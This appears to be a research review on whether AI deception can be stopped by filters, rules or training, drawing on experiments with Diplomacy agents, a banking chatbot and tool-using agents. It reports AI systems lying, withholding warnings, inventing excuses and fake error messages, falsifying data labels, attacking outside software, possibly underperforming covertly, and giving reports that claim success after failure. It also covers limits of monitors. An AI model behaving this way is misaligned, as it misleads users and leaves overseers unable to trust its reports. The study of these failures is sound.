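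A rule could catch some of this behaviour, because the game's server records which room is deadly. Casey and colleagues had three language models label what each message proposed or claimed, without telling them which room was deadly, and then used a program to combine the labels with the facts of the game. A filter with the same facts could block a message that sends somebody to the death room, but it could not stop a player from staying silent.

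Agents that stay silent may lie when someone asks them directly. In another version, the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, but not which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including a drop from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of runs with false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information.

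The game's instructions tell agents to maximise their scores and tell the informed agent that its knowledge is secret, so a model may treat deception as part of playing well. The rates are better evidence that models can deceive without lying than evidence of how often they do so at work.

### A proof about outside filters

The difficulties described so far come from missing information, so a better-informed filter might overcome them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can also fail because it can't do enough computation.

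Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation, even with many computers working at once. Cryptographers have good candidates, though no proof that any of them is secure. The formal version of the theorem relies on one candidate, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break.

Take any language model M whose outputs are varied enough. The theorem states that there is another model, M′, and a standard of harm with two properties. The outputs of M′ are harmful by that standard, and no efficient filter can tell them from the outputs of M. For any such filter:

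|P(filter blocks an output of M′) − P(filter blocks an output of M)| ≤ ε

The number ε becomes negligible as the puzzles get harder. If M is harmless, the first probability is the filter's recall and the second is its false positive rate, so the two must be almost equal. A filter that caught 90% of the harmful outputs would also block about 90% of the harmless ones. Extra computing power doesn't necessarily help, because the result applies even to filters that run longer than the model, up to a limit set by the difficulty of the puzzles.

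Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat every efficient outside filter, but not that all models do, or that any existing model does. They construct both the model and the standard of harm for the proof. The new standard agrees with the original one on almost everything that M would ordinarily write, but nobody uses it. A filter for a different standard might work well, and they point out that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. A false claim about a refund, for example, is easy to recognise when the payment log is available.

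The paper also proves a theorem about prompt filters. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in that proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. For example, people regarded one flaw as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to take more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

They conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. Part of their reasoning doesn't depend on the theorem. If a filter is much weaker than the model, it may miss what the model is doing. If the filter is just as capable, somebody has to make sure it is trustworthy, and anyone who knew how to do that could use the trustworthy system instead of the untrusted one. This problem is probably a more practical worry than the theorem for anyone screening a very capable model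 for lies.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that filters with limited access to a model cannot remove all harmful output, however much computing they use. They only sketch their proofs, and their experiments use keyword rules both to filter replies and to decide which are harmful, so the paper adds little to the case.

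Ball and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns filters that read the prompt and the answer, and they limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic's newer classifiers include a probe that reads the model's activations, so the theorem does not apply to them. That does not show that probes work, and the best-known deception probe did little better than guessing on lies that models had learned in training.

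Supporters of training might add that a probe depends on the model's own processing, so its output is no longer really an outside check. That is true, but a probe can work on a dishonest model as long as the dishonesty leaves some trace in the activations.

### How developers train honesty

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work at every stage of training, from choosing the text the model first learns from to grading its answers during reinforcement learning. The company uses many varied examples to teach the model its Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave. Training also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks. OpenAI says it wants to develop "judgment that generalizes to new situations".

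Researchers outside the large companies usually start from a finished model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *When Agents Collude* (2026) uses 10,000 examples, some in which the model discloses its relevant goals or intentions and others in which it answers follow-up questions truthfully. The researchers first train smaller models on these examples to serve as honest teachers. They give the student models lighter training on the same examples, then have them write their own replies and learn from the teachers' assessments. If this works, developers could use a weaker model they understand better to make a strong model more honest.

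Careless training can remove deception by making the model ignore its situation. Many models answer a question correctly when someone asks it neutrally, but agree with a user's mistaken belief or misstate a fact they were instructed to hide. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) finds that training a model to give its neutral answer in these situations too teaches it to ignore the context. The model then follows harmless instructions less well and becomes worse at keeping legitimate secrets, and ordinary tests of deception don't detect these problems. For example, an agent trained this way might avoid misleading anyone about Alice's reasons only by disclosing them to the whole company.

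The paper's own method, PACT, cut deception in situations outside the training data from over 50% to under 3% in two models with 32 billion parameters. Both models followed instructions and kept secrets as well as before. But the change was shallow, and further training could bring the deception back. Measures that made the change more durable also made the models worse at using context.

Casey and colleagues used their game to test an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with and without honesty training. The training rewarded honest answers over dishonest ones while disturbing the model's input, so that the preference would hold when the situation changed. The researchers who developed the training had not used this game. In 49 runs each, the original model deceived the others 86% of the time and the trained model 6%.

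They also tried steering, which adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations as it runs, without changing its parameters. At the strongest setting, deception fell to 0%. Both methods made the model less likely to get a food room to itself. The original model did so in 80% of runs, the trained model in 37%, and the most strongly steered model in 27%. This was partly because opponents reacted quickly to the model's warnings and took the rooms first.

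Honesty also didn't guarantee the other agents' safety. The trained model named the death room in 94% of runs, but at least one agent still entered it in 22%. Its warnings were short, and 37% of the other agents openly doubted them. The strongly steered model gave longer warnings, which only 4% of the other agents openly doubted, and no agent entered the death room.

Other attempts have achieved much less. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer service agents under pressure to protect a business. In one example, a customer was owed a refund because a charging station arrived without its power adapter. The untrained agent lied, while the trained one issued the refund without making a false claim. Across eight kinds of business, though, honesty training lowered the deception rate only from 21% to 17% or 18%, and the margins of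 error included no change. Training towards the business's interests produced rates of 23% to 25%.

### What the companies measure

Companies publish the results of their own honesty tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. When a task required a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to disclose the problem about ten times as often as Astra.

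These tests exaggerate how common deception is, because their designers look for difficult cases. OpenAI estimates everyday behaviour by replaying past conversations and having the new model write the final turn. It did this with users' conversations for the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), mainly to check that deception had not become more common. For Astra, it replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour of any kind, compared with 73 of Sol's. It flagged less serious misbehaviour, including overclaiming success, in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

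Outside testers found improvements as well as some worrying behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade its use. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive the projects' developers.

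Anthropic measures honesty partly through automated audits. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the main audit consisted of 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises another part of the card, lists the company's criteria, which include being truthful, expressing the right amount of uncertainty, and not creating false impressions, even through true statements.

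In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its tests also found little misaligned behaviour, including deception, in a later model, Claude Mythos 5. It expected the same of Claude Fable 5 because the two share an underlying model. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a figure of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Casey and colleagues classed Fable 5 as deceptive in all 49 of its runs as the informed agent. The results are compatible because one concerns work for a user and the other a competitive game, but a low rate of dishonesty in the work evidently did not predict honesty in the game.

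### Samples and guarantees

OpenAI gives training priority over outside checks. It calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring "an additional layer of protection", and writes in its system card that "there is no substitute for" the model's underlying alignment. But it does not treat training as sufficient, since it still monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

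Defenders of shields object that nobody can inspect a trained disposition directly. Developers can only infer it from samples of behaviour. If a model deceives nobody in n independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate of deception is below about 3/n. For Astra's 20,000 runs without a false label, that limit is 0.015%, or up to 150 cases in a million similar tasks. The calculation also covers only tasks like those in the sample. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was among the more honest models in the main Trilemma experiment, but one of the readiest to use George's appointment as an excuse. Kimi K3 deceived in every case in the main experiment but rarely took the excuse.

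Samples are even weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence either way. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Incidents can also change an assessment quickly. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

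As long as the designers' model is accurate, a shield's guarantee covers cases that no tester has tried, and it holds whether or not the agent knows that someone is watching. Retraining the agent doesn't weaken the guarantee, whereas further training can undo honesty that was trained into the agent. However, a shield enforces only the rules that its designers managed to write down. It could guarantee that Alice's agent never assigns her to a task without permission, but not that the agent gives her colleagues the real reason or tells them openly that it won't give one.

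## Can dishonest moves be listed? Diplomacy with contracts and with free conversation

How much dishonesty a rule can catch depends partly on how agents communicate. Diplomacy is a good game for studying this because players can negotiate in several ways while the board and the orders stay the same.

The seven players compete for 34 regions called supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. When two equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in. Players therefore need help from their rivals to make much progress, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep an agreement.

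Diplomacy has three forms. In No-Press Diplomacy, also known as Gunboat, players communicate only through their moves. In Restricted-Press Diplomacy, they exchange offers in a fixed format. In Press Diplomacy, they hold private conversations about anything they like.

Players can deceive each other even when they can't talk. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero. In one Gunboat game, Zijlstra played Austria and another Meta program, Diplodocus, played Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's. The support orders had no tactical use but looked like an offer to cooperate. When Zijlstra began to work with Diplodocus and left Austria a little exposed,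 it immediately attacked. No list of dishonest moves could have included those support orders, because a loyal ally might have given the same ones.

### Promises as contracts

Offers in a fixed format are easier to check because each player states exactly what they will do. Kramár and colleagues write a contract between players i and j as D = (R_i, R_j). R_i is the set of legal actions that player i may still take, and any other legal action by player i breaches the contract.

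The researchers tested two kinds of contract, both covering only the next turn. A peace contract takes effect if both players propose it, and forbids each player to move into a province the other occupies, to enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or to help another unit do so. The other kind specifies every order that both players will give, and takes effect if both choose the same proposal.

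To decide which contracts to propose and accept, the agents simulate the next turn under each one and estimate how it would change both players' chances of winning. They look for deals that benefit both sides and, following a standard rule from game theory, favour the one with the largest product of the two gains.

When contracts are binding, an action mask removes every action that would break them. Agents that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that had the same underlying strategy but could not negotiate. Agents that could agree on peace contracts won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of players who could negotiate, since each had more potential partners.

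### Breaking contracts and punishing breaches

Kramár and colleagues then removed the mask and let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator accepts a contract and then chooses its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. A Conditional Deviator simulates the next turn assuming its partner will keep the contract, then picks the orders that do best. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

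One defence is to stop negotiating with anyone who has broken a contract. This reduced the deviators' advantage, but punishing them worked better. A Sanctioning Agent behaves normally until a partner breaks a contract with it. For the rest of the game, it then chooses its orders to maximise:

V_i(s′) − αV_j(s′)

Here V_i(s′) is the sanctioner's estimated chance of winning from the next position, s′, and V_j(s′) is the deviator's. The weight α sets how much the sanctioner cares about harming the deviator, and Kramár and colleagues set it to 1.

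Suppose one set of orders gives the sanctioner a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. The first scores 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 and the second 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02. The sanctioner therefore chooses the second, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance of winning to lower the deviator's by 15. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

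A more careful deviator can still gain a small advantage. Kramár and colleagues built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and won 1.7% more often than the sanctioners. With contracts for exact orders, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often. In games where it broke a peace contract, the average breach came in turn 82 and the average game lasted 101 turns.

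Punishment is not fully stable, because it lowers the sanctioner's own chance of winning. In the example above, an agent that cared only about winning would choose the first set of orders and leave the deviator alone. The other five players would also benefit from a weaker deviator without giving up anything themselves. If deviations are common and the agents keep learning, they may learn to stop punishing, and then breaking contracts becomes advantageous again. The sanctioners may also start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe a population of sanctioners as only near an equilibrium, and suggest that repeated games against the same opponents might help.

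Sanctions, like masks, depend on a list of dishonest moves. The sanctioner punishes the right player only because it can compare the revealed orders with the contract. If the players had only agreed to "work together", it would have had to guess whether an unhelpful order was a betrayal.

### Deceiving without breaking a contract

An agent can also use a contract to mislead. Suppose a player agrees to peace for the spring turn, spends that turn moving armies up to the border, and attacks in the autumn. The player has broken no contract, even if it offered peace to make the neighbour feel safe. Longer contracts would prevent this, but a player could still offer a deal to influence what the other player believes or leaves undefended.

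A rule based only on contracts and orders can't distinguish such an offer from a sincere one. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tries to identify proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using a model from Cicero that estimates rewards. This could help a player decide which offers to distrust, but an estimate is much weaker than proof of a breach.

### How Cicero ties its messages to its plans

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played the version of Diplomacy that allows free conversation. It combines a language model with a planning program, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They trained the language model on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games between people.

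The planner steers the language model through intents. An intent is a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with that player's support, the model might write a message asking for that support.

To teach the model this connection, the researchers had to label old messages with the orders they referred to. They couldn't use the orders that players later gave, because players lie and change their plans. They therefore removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive and trained another model on the rest to predict a player's orders from the conversation. To find the deceptive turns, they estimated how likely a recipient was to complain at the start of the next turn, with messages such as "you lied to me last turn".

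The planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses the orders that Cicero intends to give. It also chooses the orders that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly give. Cicero then writes a message to match these orders. Two experts rated unfiltered messages for 126 game situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a model without intents or information about the board.

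A filter checks whether a draft message contradicts Cicero's plan. It estimates how likely Cicero's intended orders seem given the conversation, with and without the draft. Cicero discards the draft if it makes those orders noticeably less likely.

Bakhtin and colleagues report that this filter caught 65% of contradictory messages while removing 24% of all messages. The set of 1,013 messages contained only 20 contradictory ones, of which the filter caught 13. A sample this small is compatible with a true recall between about 41% and 85%. Only about one in twenty of the roughly 240 messages the filter removed contradicted the plan. The filter reduced the share of contradictory messages from 2% to about 0.9%.

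The false alarms did little harm, because Cicero could write another draft. An expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero thought many of the discarded messages were vague or poor anyway. In games against people, the filter removed 19% of drafts.

### Withholding the truth

Honest messages can reveal too much. If Cicero plans to attack Russia, the most honest message it could send Russia about its plans would warn of the attack. Bakhtin and colleagues added a second filter to prevent this. In sensitive situations, the filter compares eight draft messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and estimates how well Cicero's planned orders would then do. It discards the three drafts with the worst estimated results.

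According to Zijlstra, Cicero often sent nothing to a player it planned to betray, because its drafts were honest about its intentions and the filter rejected them all. Since the published filter discards only three drafts out of eight, other filters probably contributed to the silence.

Whether the silence is honest depends on what the other player already believes and why. If Cicero has told Russia nothing about its plans, its silence only leaves Russia ignorant, and Diplomacy players expect their rivals to keep secrets. But if Cicero agreed to a joint plan and has since dropped it while Russia still relies on the agreement, its silence preserves a false belief that its own message created. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, count a change of plan that a player doesn't communicate as deception, even without deceptive intent, because it affects the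 other player's decisions.

A rule could prevent this kind of silence by requiring an agent either to carry out the last orders it agreed to or to withdraw from the agreement before the deadline. Applying the rule wouldn't require knowing the agent's intentions, but it would require an exact record of what the agent had agreed to, which conversations, unlike contracts, often don't provide.

Cicero also made false excuses for its silence. When it was still trying to work with a player it had just let down, it quite often began the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from human players, who often write such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero repeated it to the same player. The filter for contradictions compares messages with planned orders, so it isn't designed to catch a false claim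 about the past. A rule with access to the message log could catch this one if something first recognised the sentence as a claim about when Cicero had read a message.

### When the plan changes

Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest intents at the end of the turn. A message can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it but no longer match it five minutes later.

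Earlier messages do have some influence on the final orders. Cicero chooses the action a that maximises:

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

Here u(a) is its expected score, on a scale where the average player gets 1/7, or about 0.143. The second term favors orders consistent with the conversation. τ(a) is the estimated probability that a human player would choose those orders after the same messages, and λ is 0.003.

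Suppose the conversation makes the promised orders 100 times as likely as a betrayal. Keeping the promise is then worth an extra 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014, which is about a tenth of an average player's score. Cicero would break the promise for any larger gain. A promise therefore works like a small penalty on betrayal, whereas a binding contract would rule out betrayal.

Cicero's promises about later turns are even less connected to its plans. Its planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and another model fills in the rest of the intent by imitating human players. A promise to keep out of a region next year may therefore reflect what a person would probably do.

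### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell players during a game that one of their opponents was a program, because they expected people to treat a known AI differently. They informed everyone afterwards.

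Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". They define deception broadly as any systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own.

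In the main example from Park and colleagues, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise to England.

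Cicero recalculates its plan after every message, so it may briefly have intended to help England. This seems a strained reading of the exchange, though only a record of the intents behind each message could rule it out. Even if it were correct, England would have been no better off. The promise was also conditional. An intent is a list of orders and cannot express "if anyone invades", so the filter had nothing exact to compare the promise with.

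The other examples are further from what the filter was built to check. Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Both agreements could run for several turns, while the planner considered only one. After Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The developers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce invented claims about matters such as personal life, but such a list can't cover every excuse.

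Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment must be sincere when an agent makes it, and the agent must then keep it. Meta's methods addressed sincerity, mostly for orders in the current turn, and did little to make Cicero keep its commitments. "Largely honest" may therefore fairly describe how its messages matched its immediate plans, but it is misleading about how far allies could trust it.

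### Cicero compared with human players

Cicero may still have been more reliable than the people it played against. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside several copies of Cicero. The people knew that some of their opponents were programs. They recorded their planned orders before each negotiation, and marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies. Cicero won 20 of the games.

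The researchers used a program to translate messages into orders and compare them with what players did. By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. These small differences are uncertain because only about half of the breaches the program flagged were real, and it missed about 29% of real ones.

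People suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other, in 14.4% of messages compared with 7.1%. But they were poor judges, and correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages from other people. They also lied more to Cicero than to each other, marking 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to people (about 2%) as lies.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Its strength seems to come from its moves. When copies of Cicero played each other, the best form of communication gained them only about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8. Cicero's wins are therefore weak evidence that honest negotiation is a good strategy.

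### Language models without special training

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without Cicero's planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text and lists the legal orders, so that ordinary models can negotiate and play. They tracked promises by four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the conversation, and another judged whether the model's next orders kept them.

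On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. All four broke promises to support another unit or join an attack at least 59% of the time, but broke promises to stay neutral at most 30% of the time. Promises to stay neutral are easier to keep and limit a player's options less.

These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises. They also don't measure how often the models lied. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone, so some of the broken promises may have been failed attempts to help. The judges also weren't fully reliable. When Duffy and colleagues compared three versions of the judge on 50 messages, the versions agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for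 chance.

To separate lies from changes of mind, researchers need to know what an agent planned when it made the promise. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded such plans in six simpler games. Each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the other players and then chose what to do. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the plan already differed from the announcement.

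The same model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the group's reward depended on its least cooperative member, but broke it 61.9% of the time in a game where one player had to volunteer for a costly task. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated, but only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches in the volunteering game were. A rule against breaking announcements would treat all these breaches alike. Shi and colleagues caution that the model also generates its written plan, which may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

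Going against an announcement can even leave everyone better off. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama 4 Maverick went against its announcement 98.4% of the time, usually by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one. Groups of Llama agents earned more than groups of GPT-5.2 agents, which went against their announcements almost as often but ordered expensive meals.

### How much conversation can become contracts

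The contract experiments support the view that designers can list one kind of dishonest move, the breach of an exact agreement. But the promises in these experiments were already in a checkable form, and turning ordinary conversation into such promises is harder than listing the ways to break them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues give the best estimate of how much Diplomacy talk refers to specific moves. Trained annotators translated 8,878 messages or message parts from human games into a formal notation.

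| Content | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No intended move | 4,412 | 50% |
| A move with details missing | 3,306 | 37% |
| An agreement that doesn't specify what to | 562 | 6% |
| A fully specified move | 598 | 7% |

A program could turn the fully specified moves into contracts almost directly. It could probably use the board to fill in what many of the others leave out, for instance when only one unit can make the move. That would still leave half of the messages, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Some of these are harmless, but others can mislead. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) lists reassurance as a negotiation tactic. A player who reassures a neighbour just before attacking has deceived them without promising any order.

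The share of messages that contracts could cover also doesn't measure the share of deception they could cover. One false promise of support can decide a game, so it may matter more than fifty friendly remarks. To measure the share of deception, researchers would need to find out what each message led its recipient to believe.

An experiment could combine the methods described above. Before each message, the sender would privately record its planned orders. The recipient would record the orders it expected from the sender, both before and after reading the message. A program would translate the message into a contract where possible, and the contract would count only if both players confirmed it. In some games a mask would enforce the contracts, and in others the players could break them. Another group would negotiate without contracts, because asking people to confirm their promises may change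 how they talk.

The program would also have to track which promises no longer apply. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) finds that language models handle this badly. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it, while larger ones dropped a promise when anyone directly told them they were released. Agents did better when given a ledger of their commitments and a rule about who may cancel them.

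Players might also avoid contracts. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, models sent 1,804 free messages but accepted only 3 of 46 ceasefires and 1 of 14 peace proposals. Refusing peace often made sense, because peace earned each side one point and a win earned three. If Diplomacy players refused contracts as often, the program would have few commitments to enforce, however well it translated them.

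The most important result is the share of false expectations that came from confirmed contracts in the games where players could break them. If that share were around 90%, a list of breaches would cover most of the deception in Diplomacy conversations. But if most false expectations came from vague assurances, silence or invented excuses, translating promises into orders more accurately would not address most of the deception.

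## Does dishonesty move into words when actions are restricted?

An agent can still lie under a rule that restricts only its actions. In Diplomacy, a contract can hold a player to its orders, but the player can still make false excuses about them. Similarly, a bank's software can prevent an assistant from opening an account without the customer's password, but the assistant can still falsely tell the customer that the system is down.

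Some critics of restriction suspect that blocking an agent's actions makes it more likely to lie. An agent that can't do what a user asked has to explain why, and inventing a technical fault is often the explanation that causes the least trouble. If the critics are right, a mask or shield could reduce the dishonest actions in an agent's log while making its reports less reliable, and an operator who checked only the log would see only the improvement.

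### The banking agent that blamed the system

The most direct evidence comes from *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a paper from J.P. Morgan's AI research group. It describes a test of a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The agent could discuss a customer's bill only after the customer entered a one-time password. It also had to stay in character, keep its rules secret and always try to help. The agent refused several demands for the information. When the user then threatened that the connection to the model would die, the agent answered with what looked like a Python error message. It sent similar messages twice more and went back to normal once the user offered a password.

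The researchers say that no such error existed anywhere in the system and that the agent was "playing dead". The memory addresses in the messages contain the letter w, which real addresses never do. But the messages otherwise match the format of a common Python library for retrying failed calls, and a content filter blocked some of the researchers' later prompts as attempted jailbreaks. The transcript alone can't rule out that a real failure played some part.

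Rodríguez and colleagues then tried to produce the behaviour on purpose. They wrote the agent's permitted steps as a finite-state machine, a set of states and the allowed moves between them, and deleted the move from the start to the customer's bill. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer and was told never to suggest or hint at fabrication. The researchers added instructions level by level, and from level 4 each addition ruled out a kind of reply that the agent could previously give without inventing anything.

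| Level | What the researchers added | Reply this closed | Turns with a fabricated excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | A threat of replacement, permission to give plausible explanations, and hints at made-up excuses | None | 0 of 360 |
| 4 | A dashboard with a countdown and alerts for violations | Reading out data from the prompt | 0 of 60 |
| 5 | Removal of all billing data, and alerts for stepping out of character | Admitting to being an AI | 22 of 300 |
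| 6 | A statement that the agent doesn't know the bank's policies | Citing a policy | 4 of 30 |
| 7 | A ban on taking back earlier claims, and sample fragments of error messages | Retracting | 100 of 300 |

In one set of 60 turns at level 7, 29 contained a fabrication. At level 5, the agent's prompt described only a customer records screen with a loading icon. In its replies to the customer, the agent made up an "audit restriction" and, seven turns later, a slow hand-off between the records system and a "billing module". At level 7, it completed a cut-off error message and added a 30-second timeout that appeared nowhere in its prompt.

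At a further level, the customer challenged the excuses, for instance by saying that the bank's status page showed no faults. The agent dropped its detailed technical claims and stuck to one cover story, which was just as unfounded but harder to disprove.

Once the agent had started making excuses, giving it the customer's real balance didn't necessarily stop it. The researchers inserted the balance at different points in the conversation. At level 5, the agent used the figure if it arrived on turn 5, before any fabrication. If it arrived on turn 10, after one fabrication, the agent acknowledged it but still claimed that the system had problems. If it arrived on turn 15 or later, the agent ignored it. Each of these results comes from a single conversation, so the pattern is only suggestive.

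### Problems with the bank experiment

Fabrications rose from none in 360 turns to 100 in 300, but several things changed between those levels. Before the researchers closed off any honest reply, they had already given the agent permission to offer "plausible explanations" and hinted at made-up excuses. These instructions produced no fabrications by themselves, which suggests that closing off honest replies mattered. But no session did so without the hints, so we don't know whether closing off honest replies would have been enough on its own. At level 7, the prompt also contained sample excuses.

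The zero at level 4 is also doubtful. The paper describes the agent citing "audit restrictions" at that level that its prompt didn't mention. The same kind of claim counted as a fabrication at level 5. If it had counted at level 4 too, the change would look more gradual.

The number of fabrications varied widely, from 0 to 30 per session, across eight 60-turn sessions, four at level 5 and four at level 7. One session at each level had none. Turns within a session aren't independent, because an agent that has blamed the billing module once will probably do so again. All the sessions used GPT-4o, which is now old, and Rodríguez and colleagues accept that newer models may behave better.

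The replies that the researchers call honest exits weren't all desirable. In the 360 turns without a fabrication, the agent read out data from its prompt 62 times and stepped out of character 26 times. A bank has good reason to prevent the leaks, but much less reason to stop an agent from admitting that it is a program or that it can't help.

The most important limitation for this dispute is that the experiment removed an ordinary service, looking up a bill, rather than a dishonest action. It therefore shows that an agent may lie when it can't do its job, but not that an agent deprived of a dishonest action will deceive people with words instead.

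### Concealing failure from the user

Broken tools can put an agent in a similar position even when nothing is forbidden. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as asked. The title refers to employees who hide bad news from their superiors. The researchers counted it as deception when an agent's final report suggested success but the record of its steps showed failure. They removed explicit pressure and instructions not to fabricate from the prompts.

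| Task | Average share of cases in which agents concealed the problem | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file with a broken reading tool | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| Answer from a file that lacks the information | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| Read an unreadable file that has a readable decoy beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
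| Download a file without a download tool, then use it | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Download a file that doesn't exist, then use it | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (a version of DeepSeek-V3.1) |

Some agents concealed information they clearly had. One searched a document for a drug's dose, logged "Dose found: None" and then reported a specific dose.

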